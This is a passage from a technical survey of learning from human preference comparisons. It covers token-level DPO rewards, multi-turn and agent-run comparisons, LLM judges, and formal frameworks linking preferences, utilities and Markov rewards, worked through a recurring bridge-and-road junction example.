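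where s′ is the text with the token added, and V\* takes the penalty into account. The right-hand side is the token's optimal advantage. It is also the token's reward after potential shaping, with the values as the added numbers. When the terms are added up over a response, the intermediate values cancel. Only the total reward minus the value of the prompt remains, and the value of the prompt is the same for both responses. The loss is therefore exactly the one from 2023, but the model now contains a score for every token.

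Comparisons constrain only the totals of these token scores, so the individual scores are only as good as the data. Useful scores can still emerge. In one illustrative example, Rafailov and colleagues took a model trained to summarise Reddit posts and altered a correct summary about a job offer, raising the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and changing an entry-level position to a management one. The token scores singled out the two false statements and changed little elsewhere. In a larger test on 256 posts, searching among five candidate continuations for the most probable summary improved the win rate by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Searching more widely produced much longer summaries that won less often.

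Later methods use the token scores directly. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses a DPO-trained model to estimate each token's contribution, assuming that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its tokens' rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a variant that penalizes divergence from the reference model token by token.

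The derivation requires both trajectories to start in the same state and transitions to be deterministic. Text generation meets both conditions, but a conversation does not meet the second. A user may reply helpfully or unhelpfully to the same response. The reply changes the value of the next state in a way that the model's probabilities don't reflect, so the values no longer cancel. *SP3O* cites the restriction to deterministic transitions as a reason to look for other methods.

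### Partial return or regret

Knox and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning behind ChatGPT and similar systems follows from either partial return or regret, with the same code.

If labellers judge by partial return, the learned score is the reward for one turn. Rewards add up over a conversation, so the model should sometimes accept a lower reward in one turn to earn more in later turns. Standard fine-tuning instead maximises the score of each response separately, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. Knox and colleagues call this choice unexplained, and one-turn comparisons contain no information that could justify it.

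If labellers judge by regret, the score is an optimal advantage, which already includes the effect of later turns. The model should then choose the response with the highest score, whatever the discount factor. This removes the need for the odd assumption without changing the program.

Whether the score is treated as a reward or an advantage affects what a developer can do with it. Rewards can be added up over many turns and remain valid if users start to behave differently, whereas advantages may not remain valid, as in the example of the bridge railings. Learning a reward from regret judgements requires a different algorithm, which has to re-estimate the optimal advantages every time the reward function changes during training. Knox and colleagues describe this as a research challenge for tasks as complex as those of language models.

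It also changes what labellers must be able to do. The evidence for regret comes from the delivery game, where people could see the whole map, but someone reading two chatbot responses has to imagine the rest of the conversation.

### A clarifying question

Suppose a user asks how long a game of football lasts. Of the people who ask this, 40% mean association football (90 minutes), 30% American football (60 minutes of play) and 30% Australian rules (80 minutes). The model can answer "90 minutes", or it can ask which game the user means and then answer correctly. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one 0, and 1 point is deducted for the extra turn if the model asks.

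| What the user means | "90 minutes", first response | Question, first response | "90 minutes", whole conversation | Question, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association football | 10 | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| American football | 0 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| Australian rules | 0 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| Average | 4 | −1 | 4 | 9 |

Labellers who judge only the first response by the points it earns prefer "90 minutes", whichever game they have in mind. If labellers compare whole conversations, 60% prefer the one with the question.

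A labeller who judged regret could reach the same verdict from the first responses alone, because the direct answer has an average regret of 5 points and the question has none. But the labeller would have to set aside their own interpretation and predict both the user's reply and the model's next answer. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, consider this very hard without seeing how the conversation unfolds.

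Counting wins is still a problem when labellers compare whole conversations. If 60% of users meant association football, most labellers would prefer the direct answer by 10 points to 9, even though it would average 6 points and the question would average 9.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that response-by-response labelling is one reason chatbots so often guess what a user means. They tested an alternative on real search queries for which several annotators had recorded the answers they expected. Their models wrote candidate clarifying questions, simulated users replied, and the models answered. A question ranked higher if more of the users got the answer they expected. For comparison, they also ranked the same questions using a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. They then trained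 a model on each ranking with DPO. The table shows F1, a score out of 100 that rewards giving all the expected answers and no others.

| Basis for ranking the questions | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| First response only | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Answer after the user's reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one exchange ahead helped all three models, while the single-turn ranking clearly helped only Llama 2. Part of the gap may arise because the look-ahead ranking used the known answers, which the reward model did not have. These models asked a question every time, so the table shows which questions they learned to ask but doesn't measure how well they could decide when to ask. When Zhang and colleagues let the Llama 2 version choose whether to ask, it did so in 56% of cases. Its decisions to answer directly were right 62% of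 the time, compared with 55% for random decisions.

### Turns against whole conversations

Lang and colleagues compared the two levels over longer conversations. One language model played a teacher and another played a student who, for example, liked discussion and dreaded lectures. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, did the labelling in place of a human. In the single-turn version, it compared two possible responses at each turn and was told to consider their effect on the whole conversation. In the multi-turn version, it compared only finished conversations.

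Teachers trained on whole conversations beat teachers trained on single turns 55% of the time with 770-million-parameter models and 82% of the time with 3-billion-parameter models, when both groups had the same kind of reward-based training. A method designed to find a policy that no other policy beats, used instead, raised these figures to 72% and 95%.

Lang and colleagues also tried a stronger single-turn version, which played out both responses to the end of the conversation before comparing them. With a different model as judge, training on whole conversations still won 59% of the time. They offer two explanations. First, the played-out results go out of date as the teacher changes, as they do in preference-based policy iteration. Second, a comparison at one turn only ranks responses to the same conversation so far, so it can't show that the conversation should have gone differently much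 earlier.

In a separate test, a model playing a car dealer learned from comparisons of whole conversations. It earned an average reward of 58.6, against 58.4 for a model trained directly on the sale prices, so withholding the prices made little difference. No person judged any of these conversations, so the results show only which feedback best reproduces the preferences of another model.

### Reasoning steps and text spans

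Researchers have also asked for judgements on parts of a response. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step in the solution of a mathematics problem as right, wrong or neutral, and Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had people mark the spans of text that contained errors. Both are ratings, not comparisons. They show exactly where a fault is, but somebody has to read every step. Comparisons of steps followed in 2024, when Xin Lai and colleagues paired a correct next step with an incorrect one after the same beginning of a solution. The beginning is then the state and the next step is the action, which is larger than a token and smaller than a response.

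In papers on agents, which are language models that work through a task with tools such as a web browser, "step" means something bigger, usually one complete action such as a search query together with the reasoning that led to it.

### Complete runs and single steps of agents

DPO can also compare complete agent runs, typically a successful one with a failed one. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists several variants for multi-turn tasks. Comparing whole runs has the familiar problem of credit assignment. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) notes that every action in a run receives the same supervision, regardless of what it contributed.

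Training with numerical scores has the same difficulty. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) finds that turns involving no real decision make the training signal noisier without adding anything to learn from. Many systems also split each run into one training example per turn and give every example the whole run's score. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) points out that this unintentionally makes a run's influence on the policy depend on how many turns it has.

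Two studies compared whole runs with smaller objects under controlled conditions. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, used text-based household tasks, online shopping and database queries. All their models first learned to imitate successful runs by GPT-4o. Their method then combined three kinds of comparison:

- The successful run against a worse run by the model itself.
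- The rest of the successful run, from some point onwards, against the model's own continuation from the same point. The literature calls this a step-level comparison, although it covers everything that follows the step.
- A group of actions that completes a sub-task, such as finding an object, against a group of the same length by the model.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, looked for the steps that decide whether a run succeeds. Their agent answers questions by searching the web. They started from its failed runs and proceeded as follows:

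1. At each step, a stronger model proposes five alternative actions.
2. A model scores the original action and the alternatives. The step stays in the running if the original scores low and an alternative scores high.
3. The agent takes the alternative and completes the run by itself.
4. If the new run succeeds, the alternative and the original action form a preference pair for DPO.

Preference-based policy iteration used the same kind of comparison in 2011.

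| What the training compared | Gao and colleagues, average score | Li and colleagues, GAIA | Li and colleagues, XBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 60.9 | 35.9 | 23 |
| Whole runs | 63.5 | 38.9 | 22 |
| Every step, scored by a model | – | 38.9 | 25 |
| Steps, judged by how runs ended | 63.8 | 44.6 | 24 |
| Whole runs, continuations and sub-tasks | 67.3 | – | – |
| Verified decisive steps | – | 49.5 | 29 |

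The first column is for an agent with 7 billion parameters, and the other two are for an agent with 8 billion. GAIA and XBench each contain about 100 hard questions.

Comparing steps instead of whole runs did not reliably help. It made almost no difference for Gao and colleagues, and for Li and colleagues the result depended on how they judged the steps. Skipping the check in step 3 gave them 4,126 pairs instead of 671, but the GAIA score fell from 49.5 to 43.6. When they kept the check and skipped the scoring in step 2, the score fell only to 48.5, but they used nearly three times as many pairs. Knowing how a run ends therefore helped more than a model's rating of a single action. On the easiest GAIA questions, an agent trained repeatedly on whole-run comparisons did worse by the third round than before any preference training.

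In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, removing the sub-task comparisons lowered the score more than removing either of the other two kinds. Dividing each run into sub-tasks identified by GPT-4o gave a score of 67.3, compared with 65.2 for dividing it into three equal parts. Some of the improvement came from presenting short, easy sub-tasks first. In a separate test, the score fell by 2.5 points without that ordering.

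Some caution is warranted about the margins, since 5 points on GAIA is about five questions. A step may also look "decisive" partly by luck, because a run that failed might have succeeded on a second attempt with the same action.

### Can people compare long runs?

No person compared two runs in any of these agent experiments. An agent's run may contain hundreds of actions, and there is little direct evidence on how well people compare such runs.

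In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) asked six people to compare 150 pairs of customer-service conversations in which an agent also used software tools. They had instructed the agent to be friendlier, clearer or better at solving the customer's problem in one conversation than in the other. The majority of three people picked the conversation intended to be better 73% of the time. After two language models removed pairs without a visible difference, this rose to 85% for the remaining 104 pairs. People had picked the intended one in only 14 of the 36 pairs that the first model removed, so many of the apparent mistakes probably occurred because the agent had not followed its instructions.

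In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two people used written criteria to choose between complete agent runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71 to 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but models had already filtered out the pairs they judged inconsistently, so the people saw few close comparisons.

Clear criteria seem to matter a great deal for agreement on pass-or-fail judgements. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two reviewers who had safety criteria written for each case agreed on 210 of 216 runs. In *TraceDance* (2026), two annotators agreed on 81% of 84 cases, but they marked so many responses as failures that their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.31.

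People find it much harder to say where a run went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science looked for the step that caused a long run to fail. When two of them examined the same run, they named the same step 40% of the time, and 38% of the time their answers were more than 20 steps apart. So comparing single steps would not be an easy way around the credit assignment problem, at least if people first have to find the steps that matter.

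Careful comparison is also slow. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experts needed 68 minutes on average to compare two ways of evaluating an agent, with its code and records available. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to how long it would take to compare the agent's runs.

### Models as labellers

Developers increasingly leave the comparison to a program. If a task has a checkable answer, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, the successful run counts as the preferred one. Otherwise, a language model can judge. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, a panel of models scored each run from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the scores to form pairs. Another model then compared the two runs in each pair directly, and people checked only a sample.

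Models also choose between actions while an agent is working. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) has a judge model pick one of several candidate actions at each turn. The alternative is to complete several runs and keep the best, but an agent on someone's own computer cannot easily try a task several times in parallel. Turn-by-turn selection depends entirely on the judge. With the same judge and five candidates per step, Li and colleagues got 56% on the easiest GAIA questions by picking actions during the run, and 62% by training on verified steps.

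The judges vary widely in accuracy. Chang and colleagues had 25 models score the two conversations in each pair separately, then checked how often the one intended to score higher did. Accuracy ranged from 37% for a small model, which gave both conversations the same score more than half the time, to 85% for Claude Opus 5. On average, the models were most accurate on friendliness (80%) and least accurate on clarity (62%). Since people agreed with the same kind of label only about 85% of the time, the test can't show whether the best models judge better or worse than people do.

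A larger model is not always a better judge. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared several models' verdicts on 128 runs of a phone agent with people's verdicts. The full-size GPT-5.4 agreed with people least, and it marked 27 runs as failures that people had passed.

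## Proposals for a common framework

People have compared moves in a chess game, one-second clips, courses of treatment and whole conversations. A common framework has to cover all of these, state what each judgement implies, and explain how to combine judgements into a ranking of policies. Some researchers have tried to rewrite every comparison as a comparison of trajectories. Others treat every kind of feedback as a choice guided by reward. Still others start from preferences and ask when a best policy exists.

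### Rewriting everything as trajectories

In 2017, Wirth and colleagues proposed a framework called a Markov decision process with preferences. It replaces the reward function of an ordinary Markov decision process with ρ, the probability that the labeller prefers one trajectory to another, and keeps the rest. The algorithm receives only a sample of the labeller's answers, not ρ itself.

To connect the answers to policies, Wirth and colleagues say that a policy satisfies the preference τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if it produces τ₁ with a higher probability than τ₂. Since the difference could be tiny, they turn each preference into a loss, for example

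L(π, τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = −[P(τ₁ | π) − P(τ₂ | π)],

and give each loss a weight αᵢ before adding them up. The best policy is the one with the lowest total.

At the junction, a robot that takes the bridge with probability p crosses it with probability 0.9p, falls with probability 0.1p, and takes the road with probability 1 − p. A labeller who always prefers the run with the higher return gives three answers.

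| Preference | Difference in probability | Best p for this preference |
|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing over road | 1.9p − 1 | 1 |
| Road over fall | 1 − 1.1p | 0 |
| Successful crossing over fall | 0.8p | 1 |

A robot that takes the bridge 60% of the time satisfies all three preferences, because it crosses successfully in 54% of runs, takes the road in 40% and falls in 6%. Yet its expected return is 6.8, against 8 for always taking the road. Minimising the total loss with equal weights gives an even worse policy, since the differences add up to 1.6p and the loss is therefore lowest when the robot always takes the bridge. Oddly, the loss in the last row is lower when the robot takes the bridge more often, merely because crossing is better than falling, although a robot on the road does neither.

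Weights can correct the result by making the robot take the road if the preference for the road over a fall counts more than about 2.5 times as much as each of the others. Wirth and colleagues suggest using weights this way to prevent serious accidents, but report that every algorithm they surveyed used equal weights. The right weight depends on how bad a fall is, and comparisons were meant to make it unnecessary to put a number on that.

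Most of the surveyed algorithms avoid this loss by fitting a utility function and maximising its expected value. In fitting it, they minimise errors in predicting the labeller's answers, not the loss of the policy. Wirth and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between the two is generally unclear, because the policy's results depend on the transition probabilities and the utility function does not.

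Like the 2013 survey, the framework turns comparisons of actions into comparisons of one-step trajectories. Preferring the road to the bridge at J becomes

{J, road} ≻ {J, bridge}.

This works as notation, but it can change the meaning of the judgement. Suppose the labeller prefers the road because it leads to a return of 8 instead of 6. The rewritten comparison contains only the first move of each route, and both moves have a reward of −1. An algorithm that scores a trajectory by the rewards inside it can fit this preference only by giving the move onto the road a higher reward than the move onto the bridge, which misrepresents a difference in long-term value as a difference in reward. To preserve the meaning, the rewritten comparison would need a label for the future the labeller had in mind.

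State comparisons are harder to translate, and the two surveys translate them differently. In 2013 Wirth and Fürnkranz took a preference for one state over another to mean that every action in the first state is better than every action in the second. In the 2017 survey, it means only that the optimal action in the first state is better than every action in the second.

The difference matters if the labeller prefers J, which is worth 8, to B, which is worth 7. The 2013 translation implies that driving onto the bridge from J, worth 6, is also better than being at B, which is false and which the labeller never said. The 2017 translation avoids this error by using only the road, the optimal action at J. But the algorithm can't write that comparison down until it has identified the optimal action, and identifying optimal actions is most of what it is meant to learn.

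Describing all the items people compare as trajectories gives the field a common notation and makes some hidden assumptions easier to see. However, it does not settle what a judgement means, and the ranking of policies still depends on the choice of loss and weights.

### Treating feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a framework that covers comparisons and other kinds of feedback. It assumes that a person who gives feedback has chosen one option from a set, and that people are more likely to choose options that lead to more reward. The set may be explicit, like two runs on a screen, or implicit, like all the runs a person could have demonstrated.

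Since rewards apply to the robot's runs and not to words or button presses, each option c has to be translated into a run or a probability distribution over runs, ψ(c). Jeon and colleagues call ψ the grounding function. If C is the set of options and r(ξ) is the total reward of run ξ, the probability of choosing c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β E[r(ξ)]) / Σ exp(β E[r(ξ′)]),

where ξ is drawn from ψ(c), and the sum covers all options c′ in C, with ξ′ drawn from ψ(c′). The constant β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Jeon and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that the person's choices come within some margin of the best on average, and are otherwise as random as possible.

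| What the person does | Options | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two runs | The two runs | The runs themselves |
| Demonstrates a task | Every run they could have shown | The runs themselves |
| Switches the robot off | Switch off, or do nothing | The run so far followed by standing still, or the run the robot was going to make |
| Rewards or punishes the robot | Reward, or punish | The robot's run, or the run the person had expected |
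| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they could have given | The runs that fit the instruction, all equally likely |

For a comparison of two runs with β = 1, the formula reduces to the usual logistic one. It applies less obviously to switching the robot off. Suppose the robot has just driven onto the bridge, and the person can stop it at B or let it continue. Standing still earns nothing, while continuing is worth 7 on average. If β is 1, the person would press the button only about once in 1,100 cases, so a press suggests that the robot's estimate of the rewards is wrong. If the reward for a fall were −100 instead of −20, continuing would be worth −1, and the person would press the button 73% of the time.

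This conclusion depends on what "do nothing" stands for. If the algorithm maps doing nothing to the full range of outcomes, pressing the button suggests that a fall is very bad. But if the algorithm maps it to the single most likely run, a successful crossing, the same press suggests that the person doesn't want the robot to reach the goal. Both interpretations use the same formula with different grounding functions.

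The grounding function must also specify what people judge in a short segment. Mapping a segment to itself gives the partial return model, and mapping it to the segment plus the future the labeller expects gives bootstrapped return. Regret fits less directly. In a footnote, Jeon and colleagues mention a variant that scores actions by their optimal long-term values, which is equivalent to regret for two actions in the same state. So the framework can express rival accounts of human judgement, but it gives no reason to prefer one.

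The set of options that the algorithm assumes the person chose from can also be wrong. A robot told "do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted that would probably have said "stay there". The algorithm can infer that the person probably didn't want this only if that set includes "stay there". Jeon and colleagues warn that mistakes about implicit options can make the learned rewards worse, and that a robot with a wrong model of the person may do more harm than one with a reward function written by hand.

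Jeon and colleagues also had to modify some earlier methods to fit the formula. One of these methods infers people's wishes from the state of a room. For example, an untrodden carpet beside a worn path suggests that people avoid walking on the carpet. The modified version is close to the original but not equivalent to it.

The main practical benefit is that an algorithm can combine different kinds of feedback. If these are independent given the reward, it can multiply their probabilities. It can also estimate which kind of feedback would be most informative to request. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining the estimate.

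*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections. When the person makes no mistakes, every answer reduces to the same kind of constraint, w · (Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)) ≥ 0, where Φ(ξ) lists the features of a run ξ and w their unknown weights. The kinds of feedback can therefore be compared by how much they narrow the range of possible weights. With five answers of one kind, demonstrations left the smallest range, because each demonstration rules out many alternatives. With unlimited answers, comparisons did.

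Larian and colleagues score demonstrated actions by their long-term value, but they score the trajectories that people compare by the rewards within them. Both choices are reasonable, but the researchers had to choose separately for each kind of feedback. The common formula organises such assumptions but does not test whether people behave as assumed.

### From preferences to utilities

Another approach is to ask which preferences a reward could represent, without first assuming that there is a reward. It starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires preferences between lotteries over outcomes to satisfy four axioms. Here, the outcomes are complete runs.

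| Axiom | Condition | Example at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The labeller can rank any two lotteries or call them equally good | "I can't compare the road with the bridge" is not allowed |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences cannot run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better | If the road beats the bridge, a coin toss between road and ferry beats one between bridge and ferry |
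| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Some chance of a successful crossing, with a fall otherwise, is exactly as good as the road |

If all four hold, the labeller prefers whichever option has the higher expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique apart from adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number. With returns of 9, 8 and −21, the break-even chance in the last row is 29 in 30, so the robot should use the bridge only if its chance of crossing safely is higher than that.

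A utility function may not exist even if a labeller can compare every pair of trajectories, although Wirth and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern for the claim that it always does. A labeller who prefers trajectory A to B, B to C and C to A has compared every pair, but no utility function fits those answers. If the preferences are also transitive, a utility function exists for any finite set of trajectories, but it gives only their order, which is not enough to choose between the bridge and the road. Utilities can be averaged over chance outcomes only if the labeller has preferences between lotteries and those preferences also satisfy independence and continuity.

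Even then, the theorem gives a utility for each complete run, not a reward for each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can always define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings. Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, but most algorithms need a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step.

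To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In the simplest case, without discounting, the labeller considers two histories, h₁ and h₂, that are equally likely to happen. An extra step t will come before one of them. The labeller must not care which one:

½(t, h₁) + ½h₂ ∼ ½(t, h₂) + ½h₁,

where ∼ means "exactly as good as". The general version allows a discount γ(t) that depends on the step. The five axioms hold if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

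u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of the proof written for the proof checker Lean and an algorithm that constructs the reward from the preferences.

The parcel example shows what the fifth axiom rules out. Let t be picking up a parcel at the dock, h₁ driving from the dock to the goal, and h₂ driving round the block. If the labeller only wants the parcel delivered, picking it up before h₁ is useful and picking it up before h₂ is not. The labeller therefore cares which drive the pickup comes before, and no Markov reward over locations and moves can express the task. As before, recording whether the parcel is on board solves the problem.

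Other researchers have varied the fifth condition. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, require only that adding the same step before two lotteries never changes which is better. This gives each step a reward and a factor, which may exceed 1, that multiplies all later utility. The plain sum of rewards that most preference models assume requires a stronger condition. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts Bowling and colleagues' axiom to tasks with one fixed discount factor.

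The axioms describe people's goals, and decades of experiments by psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky show that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a rational goal is different from pursuing it rationally. This is a fair defence of their theorem, but it is less useful for an algorithm that learns from comparisons, because the algorithm observes only the choices.

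### When a best policy exists without a reward

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) examines how much of this structure an agent needs. Its direct preference process consists of a finite set of observations, a finite set of actions, a fixed number of steps, an environment, and a preference relation between lotteries over complete trajectories. There is no reward, and the next observation may depend on the whole history. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a better lottery.

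Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a complete and transitive ordering, in which every pair can be compared and no preferences form a cycle, is not always enough. Their counterexample is abstract, but a safety limit at the junction has the same effect.

Suppose a successful crossing gives a return of 13, so the bridge is worth 8.7 and the road 8. The labeller accepts at most a 5% chance of a fall. They prefer any lottery within this limit to any lottery above it, and otherwise prefer the one with the higher expected return. This ordering is complete and transitive. Now suppose each run has an equal chance of starting the robot's trip at J or giving it a safe ride worth 8.

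Before the run begins, the best policy is to take the bridge whenever the robot reaches J. The overall chance of a fall is exactly 5%, and the expected return is 8.35. But once the robot is at J, always taking the bridge means a 10% chance of a fall, which is over the limit, so the best policy from there takes the bridge only half the time. No policy is best both at the start and at J, so none is optimal.

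The missing condition, which Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency, is a weaker form of independence. If B is at least as good as A, then mixing each of them with the same lottery C must leave B's mixture at least as good as A's. Mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie, but it must not reverse it. The safety limit violates consistency because the road is preferred to the bridge at J, but when each is mixed evenly with the safe ride, the bridge's mixture is preferred to the road's.

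If the preferences are complete, transitive and consistent, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists and that it need not be random. They also give a recursive test. A policy π is optimal if, after every history h that can occur and for every action a,

D(π, h) ⪰ D(π, h, a).

D(π, h) is the lottery over complete runs that results from following π after h. D(π, h, a) is the lottery that results from taking action a once and then following π. The symbol ⪰ means "at least as good as". The proof works backwards from the last step to show that if no single change of action helps at any point, no larger change of plan helps either. When the preferences come from rewards, the result reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

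This supplies part of what Fürnkranz and colleagues called the missing link between preferences and Q-learning. At J, it lets a preference-based agent check a policy by comparing one change at a time. The Bellman equation summarises the future in a number, but the recursive test has to compare entire lotteries over runs. Somebody must supply those comparisons or a way to predict them, and Colaço Carr and colleagues deliberately leave open how the agent obtains them.

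Consistency permits some goals that no reward function can express. Suppose a fall is completely unacceptable. Any plan with no chance of a fall beats any plan with some chance, safe plans are ranked by expected return, and risky plans are ranked only by the chance of a fall. The road then beats the bridge even if the bridge fails once in a billion trips and a crossing yields a reward of a million. This ranking violates independence and continuity, so no finite penalty for a fall gives the same ranking of all lotteries, but an optimal policy still exists. The same is true of a rule that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties, although that rule violates only continuity.

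On a single known map, a large enough penalty would still lead to the right policy in these cases. The difference matters when the designer must choose the penalty before knowing the risks, as with the score of −60 for a patient's death in the cancer simulation.

Most agents cannot remember their whole history. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that an agent with limited memory can be optimal only if some action is best for all the histories it cannot tell apart. If the robot has forgotten whether it picked up the parcel, and should continue in one case and turn back in the other, no policy available to it is optimal. Designers can use this result as a precise test of what an agent has to remember, but they need to know the best actions to apply it. The researchers therefore add conditions that are easier to check. The agent's features must be enough to predict the next observation and the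 next features, and the preferences must depend only on how often each combination of feature and action occurs.

### Which comparisons a reward can express

Labellers may compare whole policies or trajectories without thinking in terms of rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways a person might define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of equal length. For each, it finds tasks that no Markov reward can express.

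Suppose a robot passes two junctions and the labeller wants it to turn left at exactly one of them. The labeller ranks left–right and right–left equally, and both above left–left and right–right. Comparisons can express this preference, but adding up a separate reward for each turn cannot. Left–right and right–left together include both turns at both junctions, as do left–left and right–right, so the two pairs have the same total reward. Left–right and right–left therefore cannot both earn more than each of the other two runs.

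Abel and colleagues checked how common such tasks are. They generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. Nearly every setting included some sets that no reward could express. Rewards could express a smaller share of the sets when the acceptable policies were less alike. The result shows that the problem does not depend on one special construction, although random sets are not a sample of what people want.

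They also show that a program can efficiently check whether any reward function expresses a given task. The program calculates how often each policy is expected to visit each state and take each action, and writes every required preference as an inequality between sums of unknown rewards. Linear programming then either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist. The program needs to know the map, and a task that can be expressed on each of two maps separately may not be expressible by one reward function for both.

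Bowling and colleagues disagree with Abel and colleagues about what such examples show. Some of the examples distinguish between policies that differ only in what the robot does in a state it never reaches. Such policies produce the same runs, so Bowling and colleagues, who define goals by their outcomes, treat them as equally good. They accept that the left–right task is a real obstacle to a Markov reward, and trace the obstacle to the fifth axiom. As with the parcel, the solution is to extend the state, here by recording the first turn.

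Another solution is to specify the task differently. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines and linear temporal logic can both express the same kind of ranking as the left–right task. A reward machine gives rewards based on a small memory of past events, while linear temporal logic states conditions such as "eventually reach A". But temporal logic cannot express some rankings that ordinary rewards can.

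These results show two ways that preference-based learning can fail. If two reward functions fit the same answers, the algorithm needs more informative questions. If no reward function fits them, more questions will not help, and the designer has to change the state, the model or the way of specifying the task. Real answers also contain mistakes, so a poor fit alone does not identify the problem.

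### The gaps of 2017, revisited

Wirth and colleagues ended their survey by listing what preference-based methods could not yet do. Later work has partly addressed several of these limitations.

**Incomparable pairs.** In 2017 no method that learned a utility function could return a range of policies when the labeller's goals conflicted. Wirth and colleagues suggested learning several utilities at once. Drago and colleagues did this in 2026, though the separate goals cannot always be identified from the answers. Of the general frameworks, the 2017 framework permits incomparable pairs but does not define which policy should follow from them. Reward-rational choice assigns every option a number, which makes every pair comparable, and the main theorem of Colaço Carr and colleagues requires completeness, meaning that every pair must be comparable.

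**Different start states.** Segment-based methods now routinely compare segments that start in different states. The 2017 survey suggested using advantages to account for the value of the starting state, which is close to the regret model that Knox and colleagues proposed five years later. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) drop sequences altogether. They give a vision-language model three to five images of a robot arm, taken from any moment in any run, and ask it to rank them by progress on the task. They note that returning a physical robot to exactly the same starting position can be difficult.

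Katkuri and colleagues treat a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining image. Each choice follows the same exponential formula that Jeon and colleagues use. The method worked well on three simulated tasks, with an average success rate of 86% in its best configuration. But an image that shows progress is valuable partly for what may happen next, and the algorithm uses the learned score as a reward. This confuses value with reward, which can make an agent linger in promising states. The algorithms can now accept different start states, but researchers still need to consider whether a comparison reflects value or reward.

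**Risk aversion.** The theory is clearer than in 2017, as the examples of the banned fall and the 5% limit show. Bowling and colleagues consider a third case, in which the agent is penalised for variable returns. Suppose the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If the penalty is large, it should choose the number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if the state records the first result.

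All these results assume that preferences between lotteries are known, but error-free comparisons of single runs do not reveal those preferences. If the comparisons are weighted, as the 2017 survey proposed, the designer has to decide how cautious the robot should be.

**Mixed kinds of feedback.** Jeon and colleagues' formula directly addresses this gap, and Larian and colleagues' use of it shows that it is still practical. In earlier work, the robot that handed over bottles also learned better from a mixture of ratings and comparisons, according to Wirth and colleagues, who wanted more experiments with people. The formula needs a separate reliability β for each kind of feedback, and its assumption of independence may fail, since a person who has just stopped a robot in alarm may well judge its next run more harshly.

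**Common benchmarks.** In 2017, results on the same task were usually not comparable, but many researchers now use the same simulators. For example, UBP2, PAWS and the image-ranking method of Katkuri and colleagues were all tested on Meta-World. UBP2 and PAWS both compared segments, but UBP2 got its answers from a program with the true reward, and PAWS got them mainly from a well-trained policy. The image-ranking method compared single images and got its answers from a vision-language model. A higher success rate could therefore reflect a better algorithm, more reliable answers or an easier question. To tell these explanations apart, a benchmark would have to fix the labeller and what is compared, as well as the robot's task.
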